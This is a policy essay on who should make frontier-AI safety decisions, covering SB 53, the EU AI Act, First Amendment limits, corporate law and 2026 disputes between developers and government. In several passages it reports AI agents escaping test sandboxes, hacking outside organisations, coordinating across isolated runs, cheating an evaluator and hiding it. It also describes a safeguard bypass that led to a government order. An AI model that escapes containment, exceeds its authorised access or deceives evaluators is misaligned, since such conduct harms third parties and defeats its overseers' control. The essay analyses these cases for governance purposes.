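Norwold's advantage over outsiders is greatest on training and internal use, because hardly anyone else can observe them, and smallest on judging which capabilities are dangerous. A virologist knows better than a software engineer which instructions would help someone make a weapon, and an intelligence agency may have secret evidence of what hostile hackers still can't do. Lawmakers and officials have already partly decided what counts as dangerous. The EU Code of Practice names four dangers that every signatory must assess, and California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the number of casualties and the dollar value of the damage.

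Statistics can help decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose Norwold repairs its model and wants to be 95% confident that it escapes less than once in a thousand runs. It needs about 3,000 runs without an escape, because a model that escaped once in a thousand runs on average would have only a 5% chance of such a record. But this calculation can't show whether customers' networks resemble the test network, or whether one escape in a thousand is acceptable. The second question depends on how much risk hospital patients should bear for the sake of a useful product, and Norwold's engineers have no more expertise in that than the patients do. A developer's superior knowledge is therefore a good reason to let it measure a risk, but a weaker reason to let it decide how much risk other people must accept.

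### Pauses that developers chose

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while it strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. It also cited rapid progress in its own research as a reason. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, by which time, according to OpenAI, it had put new safety and security requirements in place.

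During the pause, OpenAI lost two weeks of training on the models it meant to sell next. Smaller runs continued, so at least some of its chips stayed in use. Outsiders can't estimate what the delay cost because OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, whereas Anthropic described a pause of its own to investors in its prospectus.

On 7 August OpenAI had also slowed development of its Astra model until it had the right safeguards for the model's cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason.

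It is unclear whether the law required the Astra slowdown. According to Axios, OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, required it. SB 53 makes large developers comply with their own frameworks. But in May OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, and OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond those requirements. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to released models, and to internal use only where a model might get around human oversight. A cyber-capable model still in development seems to fall outside it. If a court accepted this division between the two frameworks, the law would not have required the slowdown.

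The two-week training pause is closer to the second document's subject, because it followed an incident in which agents evaded controls. But SB 53 itself doesn't require a developer to stop training after such an incident, and OpenAI cited its own standards as the reason for the pause.

Anthropic responded to the pause by saying that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had disclosed a month earlier that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. SB 53 has no rule about which training environments a developer may use.

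OpenAI paused again in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network restriction. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. The September incident came about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run under new controls, which suggests its controls were still incomplete. The restart may still have been reasonable given what OpenAI knew at the time.

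OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. SB 53 would have forbidden the release only if OpenAI's legally binding framework ruled it out. By shelving the model, OpenAI gave up or postponed the revenue from it, but also avoided the duty to publish the test results.

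These episodes show that developers sometimes give up time and revenue without being ordered to. They are weaker evidence that the law can leave developers alone. The training pauses followed incidents that had already happened, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Nobody can count the times a company should have paused and didn't. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, which they consider more informative than how many times a company stopped something. They also stress that a company that slows its own work can't slow its rivals, so it may lose its lead without making the world safer.

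### Tests that reached other people's computers

Decisions about how to test a model can affect other organisations, even though they sound more internal than decisions to release one. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how, between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's training and cyber evaluations bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to be separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. No human directed the individual steps. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to organisations' live systems.

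Hugging Face and the other organisations had no say in how the developers ran their tests. The incidents are the strongest evidence that safety decisions affect people outside the company. Because the incidents happened during training and testing, a law that applied only at release would not have prevented them.

They also weaken the claim that developers know best. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using, the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting. Officials might not have done better, since an inspector would have depended on the same logs and engineers. But OpenAI would probably have benefited from having someone whose job was to investigate such traffic and who could stop the tests.

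SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of this to the state, because the known damage was to computer systems, not people. The agents did cheat an evaluator and try to hide it, but OpenAI would have been the first to judge whether this met the law's narrow test for reportable deception.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days before the Commerce Department's export-control order of 12 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

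The government didn't publish the order or its reasons, so its case has to be reconstructed, largely from Anthropic's account. Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. If attackers could do the same on a larger scale, they might gain abilities that Anthropic had meant to withhold from the public, and waiting for a full investigation would give them time to do so. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

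Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It had already argued that no developer can yet make a model immune to such bypasses, so applying the government's standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

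Anthropic had an interest in calling the flaw minor. But it says testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The dispute was about how much danger Fable added beyond what other models already posed. An official would have to test those models too to find out, and outsiders don't know whether anyone in government had done so before the order.

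Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised to give officials earlier access to future models and to provide computing power for government testing. The order therefore changed one safeguard and gave the government more influence over later releases.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the directive. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for certain activities. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to China, but Just Security called the breadth of this directive unprecedented. The two sides settled the matter by negotiation, so no court ruled on whether the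 Act allows such a directive.

### The Pentagon's demand for fewer restrictions

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had pressed Anthropic to loosen its usage restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon had used a government version of Anthropic's Claude since March 2025. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two.

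Amodei argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Anthropic was well placed to make that argument because it knew how its models fail. He also argued that existing law hadn't anticipated how AI would change surveillance, but this was an argument about what the law should permit, and Anthropic had no more authority on that than anyone else.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated it a supply chain risk under two statutes.

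The Pentagon's best argument is that commanders need to know whether their software will work. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may decline the government's business, but creates uncertainty for military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses. Anthropic answered that it couldn't control Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. The restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

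The California court ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a proper chance to respond, and misused the first statute. Judge Rita Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat. She held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not impose such broad penalties. She struck down the designation and issued a permanent injunction.

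On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation two to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority took this to include training Claude to refuse certain tasks, whatever Anthropic's motive. The majority worried that a defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress meant threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions.

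The two courts viewed the evidence differently. The California court attributed one well-known refusal to a health agency's use of the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the appeals court still gave weight to past refusals. The appeals court also relied on the possibility that Anthropic could influence Claude through training and updates.

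The upheld designation remains in force, so contractors still can't use Claude in the Pentagon work it covers, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warned. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. Since 2018, the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases.

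A developer can keep a restriction on its product if a customer refuses to buy it, but doing so becomes much more expensive when a designation also binds the customer's other suppliers. If the majority's reading stands, a developer that wants military business has a reason to train its models to refuse less. Within four months, the government penalised Anthropic for restricting one model and ordered it to restrict two others. Giving officials power over these decisions therefore won't always make developers more cautious.

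### The European Commission's power to restrict a model

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that doesn't comply can face the same fines as one that breaks the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can also demand documents and access to the model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

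Supporters of the power can argue that someone other than the developer should have the final say when a model endangers people in 27 countries. A developer might reply that Article 93 leaves officials a lot of discretion, because it allows a withdrawal where "necessary and appropriate". The procedure gives the developer some protection. The Commission may first open a structured dialogue in which the provider offers binding commitments. It must state its grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, give the provider at least ten working days to respond. Anthropic got no such period to respond before the American order took effect.

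### Four ways to affect a decision

If Norwold needed an official's permission to release its model, the official could block any release, including a harmless one. Norwold could still withhold a model that the official had approved, so its own judgement would prevail only when it was more cautious than the state. Some proposals would require licences for frontier models, but US law has no general licensing requirement. President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a government review of up to 30 days before release, but participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration would not publish the details of the review. *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried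 that officials could use their discretion against companies they were in conflict with.

**An emergency power to stop.** This power leaves ordinary releases to Norwold but lets officials overrule it in exceptional cases. How much judgement Norwold keeps depends on what triggers the power. Officials could stop almost any model if one successful bypass were enough, but they could seldom act if they had to show a serious danger beyond what existing models already create. Even if officials never used the power, it would work much like a licence if Norwold asked them before every release whether they would object.

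**Liability afterwards.** Norwold decides whether to release the model, and a court may make it pay if the model harms someone. Under strict liability, the court wouldn't have to assess whether the release was reasonable. In a negligence case, a judge or jury would review Norwold's judgement in hindsight, asking whether a careful developer would have released the model. Both kinds of liability give Norwold a reason to consider the hospital's patients, but that incentive is weakest for disasters that cost more than Norwold is worth.

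Under a **notice-only** rule, Norwold tells officials what it has found or plans to do, but makes the decision itself. OpenAI gave this kind of notice when it told the White House about the Astra delay, though a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had done so voluntarily. If officials also have the power to stop a release, a notice sent four weeks ahead gives them time to use it, while one sent on the day of release only informs them. A duty to notify therefore leaves the decision with the developer only if officials can't use the information to issue an order, or seldom do.

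## Legal limits on what a government may demand

Even a law that only requires a company to notify makes it disclose something it might have kept private. In the United States, that can be enough to make the law unconstitutional, because the First Amendment protects companies' right not to speak.

### Facts are easier to compel than opinions

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him for the omission, and in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) the Supreme Court upheld that part of the punishment. It reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding plain facts about what it sells.

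Courts usually uphold a disclosure law when they apply the test from *Zauderer*, which requires the disclosure to be "purely factual and uncontroversial", reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that courts don't always apply this test. For commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with selling something, some judges use a stricter test called intermediate scrutiny. The government must then show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. If the speech isn't commercial, courts apply strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive.

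Congress told the SEC to make companies report whether minerals in their products might have financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The SEC's rule required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down that requirement because it made companies accept moral blame for a war, but left in place the duties to trace the minerals and file a report. By the same reasoning, a law could probably require Norwold to publish that its model escaped in three runs out of a hundred. A law requiring Norwold to label the model "not shown to be safe" would be at greater legal risk, even though the three runs support the label.

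In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of two of the state's laws. One, challenged in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that California could make a company publish its existing policies, but not make it take positions on politically charged subjects. The other law required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, and the court objected that companies would have to "opine on" those risks. Those reports went to the state's Attorney General on request and stayed confidential, so keeping a risk assessment confidential doesn't necessarily make it lawful to require one.

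### What the climate ruling means for risk assessments

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about two California climate laws. It let the state require large companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. The court held that these reports are commercial speech because they state facts about the company's operations that bear on investment. But it found that California probably can't make companies report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or publish reports on the financial risks they face from climate change. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court objected that the risk reports require companies to predict things like future legislation and to make value judgements on a politically contested subject.

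The ruling is preliminary, and the judges split two to one. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the dissenting judge, Mark Bennett, would have blocked even the factual emissions reports because he believed that information doesn't become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful.

California's SB 53 calls for both facts and predictions. Norwold's escape rate is a fact about its own test, much as the tonnes of carbon dioxide a company emits are a fact about its own operations. But an assessment of catastrophic risk also contains a judgement about a disaster that hasn't happened. California could argue that this judgement concerns a product Norwold is selling, and that Norwold chooses its own thresholds and wording. Norwold could reply that the danger of AI is now as political as climate change. *November 2026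 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll that month said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

California would also need evidence. In the climate case, the court relied on studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% when companies had to report their own, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The court faulted the state for offering no comparable evidence on suppliers' emissions. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so it is too early for a good study of whether publishing risk assessments makes models safer.

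The court added that California could have regulated emissions directly instead of requiring climate-risk reports. In AI regulation, an order to keep models inside a closed network during training intrudes more on Norwold's operations than a duty to describe the risk of escape, but it may be easier to defend under the First Amendment because it regulates conduct rather than speech. A legislature that wants to intrude as little as possible may therefore choose the demand that is harder to defend in court.

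Developers can challenge rules about what a model says by arguing that its answers are also speech. Elon Musk's company xAI made that argument in 2026 against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. It said the law would force it to change the answers of its chatbot, Grok, to fit the state's views (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*).

### xAI's suit over training data

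No developer appears to have challenged SB 53. The closest case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which makes developers publish a high-level summary of the data used to train a model. The summary covers twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether any of it is copyrighted. xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued over the law at the end of December 2025.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he thought the case was too far removed from misleading advertising for the *Zauderer* test, so he applied intermediate scrutiny. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that he also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" in the end.

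The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's case and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). A broad ruling for the company could threaten SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains. A ruling for California would give those laws only limited support, because AB 2013 mostly requires facts about data, and a court could uphold it without deciding whether a state can make a developer publish a judgement about catastrophic risk.

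Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts connected to the product and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested question. A law that followed this advice could require Norwold to publish how many containment tests it ran, how the network was set up, how often the model escaped and what limit its framework sets. Readers could then judge the risk, although most would need an expert's help.

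### Why California can't easily redesign a Delaware board

Norwold has its offices in San Francisco but, like Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, is a Delaware corporation. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders. The doctrine exists because a company can't count the same shareholder vote under two states' rules.

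California has tried to get around the doctrine. A section of its corporations code applies parts of Californian company law to corporations from elsewhere if they do most of their business in California and most of their voting shares belong to Californians. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), VantagePoint relied on this section to try to stop a merger involving Examen, a Delaware company in which it owned 83% of the preferred shares. Californian law would have given the preferred shares a separate vote, so VantagePoint could have blocked the deal. Under Delaware law they voted together with the ordinary shares, and VantagePoint didn't have enough votes to block it. The Delaware Supreme Court applied Delaware law and held that the US Constitution required it to.

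A California appeals court had taken the opposite view in 1982, when it made a Utah company use California's method of electing directors. The US Supreme Court hasn't settled the disagreement, so the answer may depend on which state's courts hear the case. Either way, the section wouldn't apply to Anthropic now, because it exempts companies listed on the major stock exchanges.

In 2018 California passed a law requiring listed companies headquartered in the state to have women on their boards, even if they were incorporated elsewhere. A state court struck it down in 2022 because it classified people by sex, so the ruling did not settle whether California can decide who sits on the board of a company incorporated in Delaware.

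California has more power when a rule protects people outside the relationship between directors and shareholders. In *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), the chief executive of a Delaware company claimed that the board had forced him out for complaining about possibly unlawful conduct. A California appeals court applied California law because the ban on such retaliation serves the public and isn't a matter of internal governance. Similar reasoning supports SB 53's whistleblower protections and its duties to test models and report incidents.

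California will therefore find it easier to regulate how Norwold makes safety decisions than to regulate its board. It could require a written assessment before release with little risk of a challenge under the internal affairs doctrine. If California instead required a board committee whose members own no shares and can veto a release, Norwold could argue that only Delaware may decide how its directors share power.

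New York's financial regulation is a possible compromise. It requires financial firms licensed by the state to appoint a chief information security officer, who must report in writing to the board at least once a year. The rule applies even to firms incorporated elsewhere, and it doesn't determine who the directors are or how they vote. A state could likewise require someone to give Norwold's directors the containment results before they approve a release. Delaware could go further with the companies it charters, but they could reincorporate in another state, as Tesla did.

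### What a disclosure agency can do about votes

Congress can override state law on corporate boards, and did so when it required listed companies to have independent audit committees. A federal agency can't do the same unless Congress has given it the power. In 1988 the SEC barred stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced the voting rights of existing shareholders, for example by issuing new shares with ten votes each. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (1990), the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule. Congress had let the SEC regulate what companies tell shareholders before a vote and how the vote takes place, but not how many votes each share carries.

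The SEC could therefore make Anthropic explain on the first page of its prospectus that the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but it couldn't use its disclosure powers to ban the arrangement. The exchanges later adopted limits on voting rights as their own rules, though that route has become less certain. In 2024 another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, voted nine to eight to strike down a Nasdaq rule, approved by the SEC, that made companies report the diversity of their boards and explain any shortfall. If Congress wants frontier developers to have independent safety committees, it should require them by statute.

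### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law overrides, or pre-empts, a conflicting state law. Congress can state the pre-emption in a statute, or courts can find that a state law obstructs a federal one. The Supreme Court held in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986) that an agency can pre-empt state law only within the power Congress has given it.

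President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of 11 December 2025, couldn't repeal any state law, so it told federal officials to oppose state AI laws by other means. The Attorney General set up a task force to sue states (Justice Department, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify "onerous" state laws (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). States with such laws would lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme.

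The order singled out only one state law, Colorado's. That law required developers and users of AI to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so it had little to do with catastrophic risk. In April the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against it. According to Barnes & Thornburg (2026), the department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. It didn't claim that the order overrode the law. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but a working group convened by the governor had already proposed amendments in March.

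In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a policy statement that a federal regulatory scheme pre-empts laws like Colorado's where they conflict with it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law. A policy statement wouldn't bind the courts in any case.

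xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating work done entirely outside the state. A developer could say the same of New York's RAISE Act, since it may train and test its models elsewhere. The precedent isn't encouraging. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states.

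### What Congress might do

Congress could pre-empt state AI laws, but it hasn't agreed on how. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House asked for pre-emption again in March 2026. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required large developers to publish safety plans and have outside auditors check them every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

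The two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers mainly in those areas. The bill could therefore leave states little to regulate except the board, and the internal affairs doctrine already limits what they can do there.

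On 19 November Trahan proposed making the federal rule a minimum, so that it would override only weaker state laws. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were five days, New York's 72-hour deadline would stand, but the federal one would replace California's usual 15 days. Other comparisons would be harder. If one law required an annual audit and another required more detailed publication, somebody would have to decide which protects people better.

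The technology industry wants a single set of rules. Its trade group CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that pre-empting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. State requirements for frontier developers vary less than the number of laws suggests, since New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California.

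Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues note that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. But a federal floor still needs Republican votes, because most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and about 290 in the House.

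### Trade secrets and redaction

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide test data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for revealing them. Monsanto had a claim over data it submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not over data it submitted after Congress had warned companies that officials might disclose it.

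Advance warning doesn't always protect the government. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required cigarette makers to give the state each brand's ingredients, which it could then publish. xAI makes a similar claim against AB 2013, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to National Law Review's *The Unmaking of Grok* (2026). But the high-level summary of training data that AB 2013 requires reveals much less than a list of a brand's ingredients.

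SB 53 reduces this problem by letting a developer redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. Norwold could reasonably redact the flaw that let its model escape, since publishing it would help attackers. But it would struggle to justify redacting the escape rate, which doesn't reveal how the model escaped.

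Norwold makes that choice first, and nobody in California's government automatically receives the full text. The Attorney General could demand it in an investigation but would need a reason to open one. The confidential summaries and incident reports that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from the state's public records law. Illinois does better, because its auditors will see the unredacted documents. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 let state officials see a developer's safety protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required.

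Staff can sometimes show officials what a company has blacked out. A 2016 federal law protects anyone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. If Norwold's head of safety believes the company broke its framework, she can give the Attorney General the test logs. If Norwold followed its framework but the framework was lax, SB 53 still protects her job when she reports a serious danger. However, the 2016 law might not protect her for sharing the logs, because she wouldn't be reporting a breach.

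### What the European Commission can request and inspect

None of these American doctrines limits the European Commission. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation that the Act requires providers to keep, and anything else needed to check compliance, including the results of safety tests. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants, and set a deadline. It can fine a provider for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

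If the documents aren't enough, or if the Commission is investigating systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including the source code. The Commission could therefore ask Norwold for the logs of all hundred runs and then have its own expert repeat the test. SB 53 gives no Californian official that power. But the articles on general-purpose models don't let the Commission search a provider's offices, which it can do in competition cases.

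A provider can't refuse such a request merely because the answer contains trade secrets, but the Act requires the Commission and its experts to keep those secrets confidential. A Commission official may therefore know more about an American model than anyone in the US government, unless the developer has volunteered the same information to US officials.

EU law protects companies' freedom of expression and freedom to do business, but courts weigh these against the public interest and have accepted demanding rules. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice upheld health warnings covering 65% of a cigarette pack and a ban on some statements on packs, even true ones. EU law also sets targets for the share of women on the boards of listed companies. Those targets apply only to companies with a registered office in the EU, so a rule on safety committees with the same scope would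 not cover a Delaware corporation like Norwold.

European law has its own distinction between facts and opinions. In *Orkem* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer questions of fact, but can't make it admit to breaking the law. The same principle probably applies under the AI Act. If so, Norwold would have to tell the Commission how often its model escaped, but could decline to say whether releasing the model was illegal.

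## The case for drawing the line there, and the case against

Within those legal limits, a legislature still has to choose how far to reach into a developer. The proposal to regulate the conditions of safety decisions, and leave the decisions themselves to the company, rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders can verify a developer's money, interests, compute and structure without judging whether its models are safe.
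2. The knowledge needed for safety judgements sits inside developers and changes faster than rules do.
3. People make better judgements when they have fewer conflicting interests and work in a better-designed organisation.
4. Officials who dictate safety decisions do harm of their own: they freeze methods in place, they may use the power for political ends, and they take on blame that belongs to the company.

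The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these premises, because officials' orders might cause some harm but prevent more. The argument also needs a comparison between the mistakes developers would make if left alone and the mistakes officials would make in overruling them.

### Facts an outsider can check

An inspector can count the votes in Norwold and read its compute contracts without judging whether three escapes in a hundred runs are alarming. But some of the facts she would check, such as safety spending and sometimes training compute, depend on how somebody classifies them. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask what would count as training if models kept learning after release. All the compute used to serve customers might then count, and the threshold would no longer distinguish between models. They also imagine a developer that uses a large model to find a more efficient design, then trains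 a small model with it. The small model would stay below the threshold even though its abilities came partly from the large one.

These questions are hard, but they are accounting questions. Accountants also argue about when a company has earned its revenue, and the law still requires companies to keep accounts. If Norwold puts a content filter in the wrong column, a figure in its report will be misleading, but nobody will have released or withheld a model because of it.

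Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid many of these problems by basing legal duties on a company's spending. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year or plans to this year. If Norwold split itself into two companies that spent $600 million each, the law could combine their spending, as banking regulators do with companies under common control. The split would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier.

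A spending threshold would miss small companies that learned to build dangerous models cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer to it. A regulator can use verifiable facts such as spending to decide which companies to watch, but only while dangerous models are expensive to build.

### Knowledge inside the company

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) explains why developers know so much more about their models than everyone else. Researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, and inventors must publish how their invention works to get a patent. But university researchers can't rebuild the largest AI models and experiment on their training, and the people who could explain those models are mostly employees bound to secrecy.

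Hadfield proposes a national register in which developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models are, what data and compute went into them, what tests they ran, and what they know about the risks. A model wouldn't have to pass any test to be registered. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work. Officials could halt a model by suspending its registration, which would give them some power over releases.

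Governments can hire experts too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues for private regulators over a government agency, but he doesn't count recruitment among the problems peculiar to government. He notes that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired able people. He worries more that agencies adopt new technology slowly and that Congress underfunds them. The Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, for example, has had bipartisan support but not enough money to do the job properly. Pay is another obstacle. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, more than Congress lets civil servants earn.

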